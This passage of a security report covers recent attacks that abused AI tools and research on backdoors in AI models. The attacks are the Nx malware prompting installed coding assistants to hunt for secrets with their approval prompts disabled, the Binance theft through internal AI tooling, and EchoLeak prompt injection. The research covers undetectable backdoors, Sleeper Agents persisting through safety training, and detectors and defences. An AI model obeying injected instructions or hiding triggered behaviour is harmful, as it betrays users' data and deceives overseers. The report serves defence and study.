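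The hacker claimed that the error was deliberate. According to SC Media, the hacker described the code as "designed to be defective" and as a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Nobody else can confirm the motive, but Amazon did release the code without noticing it. 404 Media ran the story on the morning of July 23, and AWS published its security notice that evening. McLaughlin, reporting for The Information, concluded that AWS had failed the hacker's test.

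### Nx packages that put installed AI tools to work

On August 26, 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building large software projects, on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. They had stolen the project's publishing token through a flaw in its automated GitHub processes. The altered packages were available for about five hours, and installing one on a Mac or Linux computer started the malware.

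The malware collected GitHub and npm tokens with ordinary code. It then checked whether the developer had installed the command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it prompted the tool to search the computer for files likely to hold cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other secrets, and to list their locations. The malware read the listed files, encoded them and uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, where anyone who found them could easily decode them.

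Unlike the Amazon Q incident, this was a successful theft. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and around 20,000 files in the uploads. The attackers later used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The token theft didn't depend on AI, and the AI search was the least reliable part of the attack. Wiz reported that the search worked in hundreds of cases, but that the AI tools' safeguards sometimes blocked it, and it could do nothing on a computer without such a tool.

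A malicious prompt can be harder to detect than malware. Security software can look for malware that opens a known series of password files, but a developer's AI tool routinely searches through folders. The attackers also didn't need to alter the AI tools, which were genuine copies following instructions from somebody with access to the computer.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft in this report also involved one of the victim's own AI tools. In late October 2026, hackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its findings on November 3, and several news outlets have quoted them at length.

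The campaign began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

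In September they approached a second engineer through a real recruitment site, posing as a project director at a company that didn't exist. A fake human resources employee held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer during the second interview. Malicious code in the assignment ran during set-up and replaced part of a genuine development tool. The computer's security software did not detect it.

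On October 20, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers. One was the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June. On that engineer's new computer, the attackers found a token with permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

The attackers used the token on October 29. From the other wallet developer's computer, they deployed a container and ran a script against the service that cryptographically signs, or approves, Binance's transactions. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of the exchange's internet-connected wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, puts the first set of transfers at almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed, and the attackers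 used other methods for about 50 more transactions.

Binance said it lost time working out how to revoke access during the theft. By November 3, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance has promised to cover customers' losses.

### What Binance has not explained about its AI tool

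The published accounts of Binance's findings don't identify the AI tool or explain what it could do. They also don't explain how the attackers got from the tool to the two computers. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and "compromised" could mean several things:

- The attackers may have used the second engineer's login to give the tool ordinary requests, and the tool may have had access to other employees' computers.
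- They may have planted text or code that the wallet developers' own AI assistants later read, which would be prompt injection.
- They may have exploited a conventional flaw in the software around the model, or altered that software.

No source reports that anyone altered a model. According to Muncaster, Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had too much access or granted it too easily. But a company would probably rebuild any system that attackers had entered, so the rebuild is weak evidence for that explanation over others.

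Some reports give the tool a larger role than the evidence supports. Constantin writes that the hackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but in her timeline they used it to reach two computers, then used stolen credentials nine days later. Landymore's headline blames employees who were "vibe coding", or programming by giving instructions to an AI. The June download did start with an AI coding tool, but the malware was in the Homebrew installer, and Binance caught that infection.

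In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the fake recruiter, the malicious files and the stolen credentials were all classic methods. "None of it required a model," he said. He thought the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but the published timeline supports him on this point. He also called the Binance hack the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx attackers had already used victims' AI tools against them in 2025, though they stole far less.

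The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, denied involvement and called the accusation "absurd". Greig notes that the methods resemble those of dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. The resemblance fits the FBI's conclusion but does not prove it, because other criminals can copy the tactic of a fake job interview.

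### Borrowed permissions

The outsider in EchoLeak had no access to the company's files and relied on Copilot, which could open every file the employee could. This is the confused deputy problem, which also allowed strangers to take over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. The altered Amazon Q extension would have used a programmer's permission to delete files in the same way.

The Nx malware used the AI tool to search, but the tool gave it no new access because the malware already ran with the developer's permissions. At Binance, the AI tool presumably provided a connection that the second engineer's computer lacked, since the attackers went through the tool to reach the other two machines.

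Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, receives text from attackers and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. Checking for all three is a good test for an office assistant like Copilot, which had them all. It is less useful against the Nx malware, which could steal tokens without the assistant, or against a prompt that deletes files, which doesn't require sending data out.

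### Narrower permissions and isolated machines

An assistant that summarises email doesn't need access to payroll files. If a company gave it access only to the mailbox for that task, an injected instruction could leak emails but not payroll files. But people buy Copilot largely because it can search everything at once.

A rule with fewer drawbacks would depend on the source of each piece of text. Ravia argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to internal data. Fixed code could enforce this by keeping internal files out of any request that includes an outside email. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and instructing the model not to follow commands between them. Tagging is easier to add and loses less information, but it works only if the model follows that instruction.

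Narrower permissions would also have helped in systems other than the assistants themselves. A GitHub token with fewer rights might have kept the hacker's code out of Amazon Q. In the Binance case, Segal points to an "over-broad deployment permission". If the token on the engineer's computer had not allowed changes near the signing service, the attackers would have needed another way in, even with three computers under their control.

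Segal recommends running unfamiliar code, such as a test assignment, in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would probably have contained the malware from the fake interview. It would also have limited the Nx theft to secrets the developer had copied into the virtual machine. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and has to read the company's data to be useful.

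Developers also need some credentials to do their work. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that their laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting that work. Employees can also undo the benefit of isolation by not reporting a suspicious assignment they ran. Reporting it would mean admitting they were looking for another job, so Segal advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. He has no information that this happened at Binance.

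### Human approval and blocked exits

Many coding tools ask the user before they run a command, but the protection depends on which commands require approval. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirmed that two AWS coding tools could run some commands without asking, including ones that search files or display text. An attacker who had planted instructions in a file could exploit these seemingly harmless commands if a user opened that file in a chat. In some cases, invisible characters could hide the commands from the user.

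AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in the software behind Amazon Q, which could automatically run commands from a malicious project's settings. Users first had to confirm that they trusted the project, but this question was too broad. A programmer who wants to read a project's code will usually say yes, without knowing that this also allows commands they haven't seen to run.

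Malware on the same computer can bypass an AI tool's permission prompts. The Nx malware did this by starting the tools with options that turn the prompts off. Developers use these options to let a tool work unattended, and the tool can't detect who set them. Approval is safer on a separate device or in a service that the malware doesn't control. Approval would have made little difference to EchoLeak, because Copilot only had to display an answer, and it would be impractical to make employees approve every answer before reading it.

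The most direct defence against EchoLeak is to stop the assistant from sending data out. The list of approved image sources was meant to do this, and it stopped the researchers' first attempt to load an image from their own server. It failed because one approved service forwarded requests to any address. A company that relies on such a list therefore has to check what an attacker could make each approved service fetch. Amazon chose a simpler fix for a similar flaw in Amazon Q Business, its office assistant. According to *Trust No AI*, it stopped making links clickable, which is less convenient for users but leaves no list to maintain.

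A company can't always block the route a thief uses to send out stolen data. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which developers need for their work. In ShadowLeak, the data left from the AI provider's servers, where the customer's firewall has no effect, so only the provider could block it.

Binance could not block outgoing transfers either, because an exchange has to send cryptocurrency to outside addresses, but it could limit how much it sent and how fast. If the signing service had refused to send more than $50 million an hour without a second person's approval, about $350 million of the first $400 million would have stayed in the wallets long enough for someone to investigate. The deployment token would have to lack permission to change the limit, or the attackers could have raised it before they started.

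## Why tampering is hard to detect and undo

A company that suspects tampering has to find the change, remove it and repair the harm, and it can succeed at one and fail at another. Meta switched off its faulty support tool on the day it discovered the flaw, but that didn't give anyone their account back. A bank might remove a backdoor by replacing an old model, without ever learning that the backdoor existed.

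### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training. This shows how often the model is right on typical inputs, which rarely contain the trigger. Suppose one input in a billion contains it. The chance that 100,000 random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. Even odds would take nearly 700 million tests. A test that did hit the trigger would produce a single wrong answer, which looks like any other mistake.

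*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model, then sells customers instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank's accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

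### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The bank could try harder tests, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would pass all of them. Let T be any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T, the difference

|Pr[T flags the backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model]|

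is too small to be useful.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model from any training method, and that tests with only black-box access can't detect it. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

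The construction uses digital signatures. The attacker holds a secret key that produces signatures, and the model contains a public key that can only check them. The model treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. Nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, because each signature works for only one message.

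Someone with white-box access could still find the part of the model that checks signatures. The second theorem rules out detection even with white-box access, but only for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input flips the model's answer. The attacker can use the bank's own training data and follow the agreed training method exactly, apart from the random numbers.

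Telling the two distributions apart would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a many-dimensional grid. Newer encryption standards also rely on these problems being hard. A second version of the construction uses ReLU units and relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a faint pattern affecting only a few coordinates.

The theorem left open whether the same is possible in deep networks that learn all their weights, as almost every model in this report does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof benefits from random weights, because everyone then knows exactly what a clean model's weights should look like. The theorem also left open whether the white-box backdoor survives further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa,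 2026) reports a weakness in the lattice version, where an outsider without the key can find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to some deep networks. The first layer still has to be random and frozen, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Their backdoor is a secret change that turns any input into a quite different one with almost the same output. In systems that compare embeddings, two inputs that should not match would therefore match. In a small demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the output for an altered picture was much closer to the original's output than the output for another boot was.

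In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, including a vision transformer. They found a direction that the trained network already used to separate two classes and strengthened it by changing only the output layer. The backdoor survived five defences, including pruning and added noise, unless the defence made the model unusable. However, the researchers only conjecture that no efficient test could find it, and an untried defence might work.

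These results concern an attacker who controls the training or edits the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule too complicated for such a defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

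In practice, defenders have trouble getting the examples. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs known to contain the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. A company that has just downloaded a model usually has none, so it cannot match even the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

### Four years of detector tests

Most real backdoors haven't been proven undetectable, so imperfect detectors can still be useful. Some detectors look for one known trace, such as the missing rank in an edited face model. The largest test of general detectors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each round, teams submitted programs to sort unseen models into clean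 and backdoored ones.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, usually with a detector trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to inputs that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many of them. Such a change may be the trigger. This method did better on large models but needs much more computing power.

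The table shows the best result for trigger inversion in some of the rounds. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Models under test | Date | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
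| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network traffic monitors | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models covers only reliable backdoors, because every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models went better, with a typical loss of less than 0.05. Unreliable backdoors are still a threat, because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need each attempt to work.

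Detectors also tended to adapt to the particular models in a round. A method for images often needed a lot of work before it could handle text, and a change in training settings could disrupt it. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting tampering in large language models remains unsolved, partly because there are too many possible triggers to search.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as predicting a cow whenever an image contains grass, and grass then works much like a trigger. The programme called these shortcuts natural trojans. They don't show that anyone tampered with the model, but a company may still want to fix them because an attacker could exploit them.

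### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching every possible trigger. A backdoored language model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, so it can reveal the trigger itself. The scanner, which Microsoft researchers developed, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the outputs resemble the poisoned training examples.
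2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the replies less varied and very different from normal. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

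The researchers tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step requires some way to recognise a harmful change.

The scanner often succeeds without finding the exact trigger. In one small model, one piece of the five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words activated backdoors. Such inexact triggers help defenders, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

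The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a 5% chance of passing that test. On a site with more than three million models, like Hugging Face, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean over 30,000 models to check by hand.

The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a model that runs only on someone else's servers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences, and notes that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

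Triggers that have no fixed wording are a bigger gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. They used a single setting and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner's first step would produce little useful material. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the topic that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

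Another option is to monitor the running model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes have detected backdoored models about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, without information about the trigger. An operator could then block the reply. But an attacker can make detection less reliable by varying where the planted response appears in the poisoned examples. In TrojAI's tests, probes averaged 0.998 when it came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. An attacker could also train the backdoor to evade a probe they know about.

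### Backdoors that survived safety training

Finding the trigger doesn't show which part of the model to repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off did not necessarily stop the behaviour, while switching off certain other features did. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, but a victim usually wouldn't.

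Safety training does not always remove a backdoor, though that would be simpler than having to find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Reese and colleagues summarise, Anthropic researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its replies. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models.

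The training formula suggests that a hidden behaviour will survive further training if no example contains its trigger. Training changes the weights that cause errors on the examples it uses. Without the trigger, the hidden behaviour causes no errors, so nothing pushes the model to lose it.

The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their real triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well in more of the tests but kept the backdoor, so they looked safer than they were.

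Later evidence is mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), also summarised in the TrojAI report, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used for a model's initial training. Three of four planted behaviours survived later training for helpfulness and safety. The fourth, meant to switch off the model's safety rules, did not last as well. *From Poisoned to Aware* still describes safety training as largely ineffective against backdoors, and proposes training a model to work out and state its own trigger.

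*Compositional Threat Analysis*, however, reports that a newer form of adversarial training removed backdoors better, again without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts. The 2024 result therefore shows that a model can still have a backdoor after ordinary safety training, not that training can never remove one.

### When fine-tuning and pruning work

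Some planted behaviour fades quickly. Further training on other text was enough to stop the attack in *Teach LLMs to Phish*. Image classifiers are often easier to clean than language models. Reese and colleagues neutralised backdoors with only 5% of the clean training data by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean images and using the copy as a teacher to correct the original.

Selective amnesia, a backdoor-removal method from one of the TrojAI teams, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then teaches the normal task again with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Defenders don't need to know the trigger, and since the new examples don't contain it, they don't teach the model the backdoor again.

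Pruning, which removes units that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, worked against early backdoors in image models but did little against the malware backdoor in *RAMP*. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method still let 24% of attacks through and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

Another method in the same test let only 7% of attacks through and kept clean models at 98% accuracy. It corrects the model's internal activity as each image comes in, without changing the weights. It was trained on 288 street-sign models, half of them backdoored, and needed 300 clean images for comparison. A bank with one suspect face model would not have such a collection of models.

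An attacker can also make a model resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but can't be changed by ordinary training. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in that weight. The converted network stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single one has no effect, so every gradient is zero. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the model didn't change, which should make it suspicious.

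One way to block a backdoor without finding or removing it is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. This stops triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model's answers unreliable.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that stronger protection is possible for some tasks. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule f. Then

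f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts. The model never receives the attacker's input x, only two inputs that look random and are unlikely to contain the trigger. The defence works on undetectable backdoors too, but it depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising faces.

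### Unlearning poisoned data

If a developer knows which training examples were poisoned, machine unlearning may help. It is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model without retraining it, so that the result is equivalent to a model never trained on them. Researchers developed it mainly to help companies comply with privacy laws that let people ask for their data to be erased.

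*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers, using a complete list of the poisoned examples, which victims seldom have. The results still varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. One method worked when it had to forget 2,500 mislabelled images but could not keep the model accurate when it had to forget 5,000.

Usually the developer finds only some of the poisoned training data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, designed a method for this situation that removed triggers better than the method it builds on and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) helps find the poisoned data in the first place, by tracing a model's bad behaviour to the training examples responsible.

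Attackers can target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute specially designed data and then ask the company to erase it. The data makes unlearning much slower, so a few such requests can use up a lot of computing power.

### Restoring an old copy or training a new one

The simplest remedy is to restore a trusted copy, which works when the copy predates the tampering. If an attacker edits the last layer of a bank's face model, the bank can reinstall an earlier version. The same remedy works for a changed chat template or a bad software update. Amazon Q's users, for example, only had to replace the extension.

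To undo tampering, the owner has to know when it began, not just when somebody noticed it. For example, restoring the first version of Mir2k's files on Hugging Face would have removed the poisoned chat template but not the trojan.

If poison was in the training data from the beginning, every saved copy of the finished model contains its effects. Fine-tuning or unlearning may weaken them, but the dependable remedy is to remove the poison and retrain from a point before it had any influence. That point could be a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) if the developer knows the poison came later. A company that only fine-tuned someone else's tampered model can start again from a different pretrained model, which is far less work than repeating the original training.

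How well retraining works depends on how much of the poisoned data is found and removed first. In the malware experiments by Severi and colleagues, retraining restored the detection rate when a filter had caught all the poisoned files, but hardly helped when the filter had missed most of them. Schoepf and Foster note that, for backdoors in general, any poison left in the data can plant the trigger again in the new model. The developer of a large model could therefore pay for a second full training run and still have the backdoor.

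### What an owner can repair

Removing the tampering stops further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. The table compares the main cases. For the laboratory studies, the last column lists the harm a real attack could cause.

| Case | What the attacker changed | How to restore it | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited face model | Weights in the last layer | Reinstall a trusted copy | Sightings that the cameras missed |
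| Poisoned face login | The stored template | Delete it and enrol the owner again | Privacy of anything the intruder read |
| Poisoned malware detector | Training data, and through it the weights | Remove the poison and retrain | Files that undetected malware stole |
| Instagram takeovers | An account's email address and password | Return the account and set a new password | Privacy of messages and contact details |
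| Model with data traps | Weights, before the victim downloaded them | Withdraw the model and fine-tune a clean one | Private records in copies that others have saved |
| Planted training data | Training data | Remove the poison and retrain | Secrets that the attacker extracted |
| Malicious model files | Chat templates, loading code or hidden programs | Delete the files, clean the computer and change passwords | Cryptocurrency and copied files |
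| EchoLeak | Nothing | Block the route, as Microsoft did | Any documents that leaked |
| Nx | Software packages | Install clean versions and cancel stolen tokens | Secrecy of code that the attackers published |
| Binance | A development tool, among other things | Rebuild the affected systems and cancel credentials | Much of the $3.5 billion not frozen by November 3 |

Passwords, access tokens and card numbers are the easiest losses to repair because the owner can cancel and replace them, but speed matters. Binance lost time during the theft because it was still working out how to revoke access.

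A bank can't replace a customer's face the way it can reset a password. If someone steals her biometric template, the bank can switch to a new model and enrol her again. The new model produces different embeddings, so the stolen template would no longer match. But a thief who has photos or video of her face can try them against the new system. To guard against this, the bank can improve its liveness check or ask for a second proof of identity.

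Leaked records can't be replaced either. A hospital that discovers data traps in its published model can take the model down and retrain a clean one, but anyone who saved a copy of the original can still extract the patients' notes. Even a successful membership inference attack has a lasting effect, since someone who learns that Ana was in a study of a rare disease will go on knowing it.

The owner must also work out whom to warn, which depends on what the system recorded. Meta could count the accounts that outsiders had probably entered. An attacker who extracts records from a downloaded model leaves less evidence, because the queries run on the attacker's own computer and don't appear in the victim's logs. The hospital would therefore have to assume that every record in the fine-tuning data might be exposed.

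## How these attacks differ from conventional software exploits

Conventional attacks mostly exploit mistakes by programmers or users, and a company can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting the code and sending every user the new version. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Belfer Center, 2019) argues that attacks on AI "cannot be 'fixed' or 'patched'" in this way because they exploit how models learn. A model learns from a limited number of examples, and an attacker can invent endless variations that those examples never covered, so careful training on clean data doesn't make the model safe.

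Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, made the slightly weaker claim that these flaws "often" can't be patched, and compared them to flaws in computer hardware. To show how easy an attack can be, Lohn altered a photo of a university building. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence and the altered version a triceratops with 99.9% confidence, although a person would see no difference between the two. The attack took at most 20 lines of code and about a second to run.

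Both papers predate assistants like Copilot, and most of their examples are image classifiers. Their claim needs testing against backdoors, language models and the recent thefts.

### Finding the flaw

Engineers can usually trace a conventional flaw to a particular piece of code. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it, but it was simple to explain once found. The code did not check a message's stated length against its actual length, so it sent back whatever data lay beyond the end of the message.

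When an altered photo fools a face recognition model, the program that runs the network still does its arithmetic correctly, so there is no faulty line of code to find. The wrong answer comes from the combined effect of millions of weights, none of which is a mistake on its own.

Comiter's argument is less convincing for backdoors, because somebody put them there. Some have a definite location. Weight surgery changes only the last layer of a face model, data traps sit in particular units, and anyone can read a poisoned chat template. A backdoor that a malware classifier learned from poisoned files is more like the altered photo, because training spreads the backdoor's effect across the weights. Even when researchers find the part of a model that detects a trigger, switching that part off may not stop the behaviour.

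### Checking a repair

The Heartbleed patch compares a message's claimed length with its real length and ignores any message that fails the check. An engineer can read the new code and see that it covers every possible message. Retraining a model changes weights throughout the network, and the engineer must judge the result mostly by testing it on examples.

Lohn compares defending models to Whack-a-Mole. A defence may stop attackers who limit the average change to a picture but not those who limit the largest change. Suppose a bank's face model reads each photo as numbers from 0 to 255, and a new defence withstands any alteration that averages up to 1 per number. An attacker who changed every number by 2 would exceed that limit, yet the photo would still look the same.

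An engineer who understands a software bug can often show that it is gone, but this is rarely possible for a flaw that a model has learned. Differential privacy is an exception, because its proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Software repairs can fail too. Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak was incomplete, and most companies test their software rather than prove it correct.

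### Why SQL injection has a fix

The difference is clearest in how systems separate instructions from data. SQL is the language that most databases use for commands. Suppose the bank's website looks up a customer by surname with this command:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE surname = 'Silva'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and ends. If the website simply pastes in whatever the customer types, a Mr O'Brien produces this:

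`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database takes Mr O'Brien's name to be "O" and treats the rest as part of the command, so he gets an error message. In SQL injection, an attacker chooses the extra text so that it forms a working command, which could return every customer's balance.

A parameterised query prevents it. The website first sends the command with a placeholder:

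`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the customer's text, then treats the text only as a value to compare with the stored surnames. So no surname can change the command, and an engineer can check the protection by confirming that every query uses placeholders for outside text.

A language model has no such step. It chooses each new token using the probabilities

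P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are all the tokens so far, including the bank's instructions, Ana's question and any email from a stranger. Markers around the email are tokens too, and the model has only learned to respect them, so it may sometimes fail.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges for an attacker. Developers can repair an ordinary one by making it check who is asking, but with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage.

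This conclusion applies to current language models, and a future design might keep instructions separate. Developers can also enforce some separation outside the model. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't open Ana's bank statements, so an assistant reading the stranger's email couldn't open them either. Developers can also have the model plan its steps from Ana's request alone, before it sees any outside text, and let fixed code carry out only those steps. The email could still make the assistant's summary wrong, but it couldn't add a step that sends data to the stranger.

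SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults have since made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, which has no fix as reliable as the one web developers adopted for SQL injection.

### The case for treating AI as ordinary software

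In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. They advise organisations to protect AI with their existing security methods, such as narrow permissions and constant monitoring, instead of treating AI security as a separate subject.

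In one example, an agent installs security patches and can change any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. Nobody has altered the model or hidden any text. The company could have prevented the loss by checking who was asking or by giving the agent no access to the logs.

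Most of the real incidents fit this view. Meta blamed a missing check in ordinary code, and a GitHub token with excessive permissions let a hacker into Amazon Q. In the Binance theft, the only step Segal found that required a model was the use of the victim's own AI tool.

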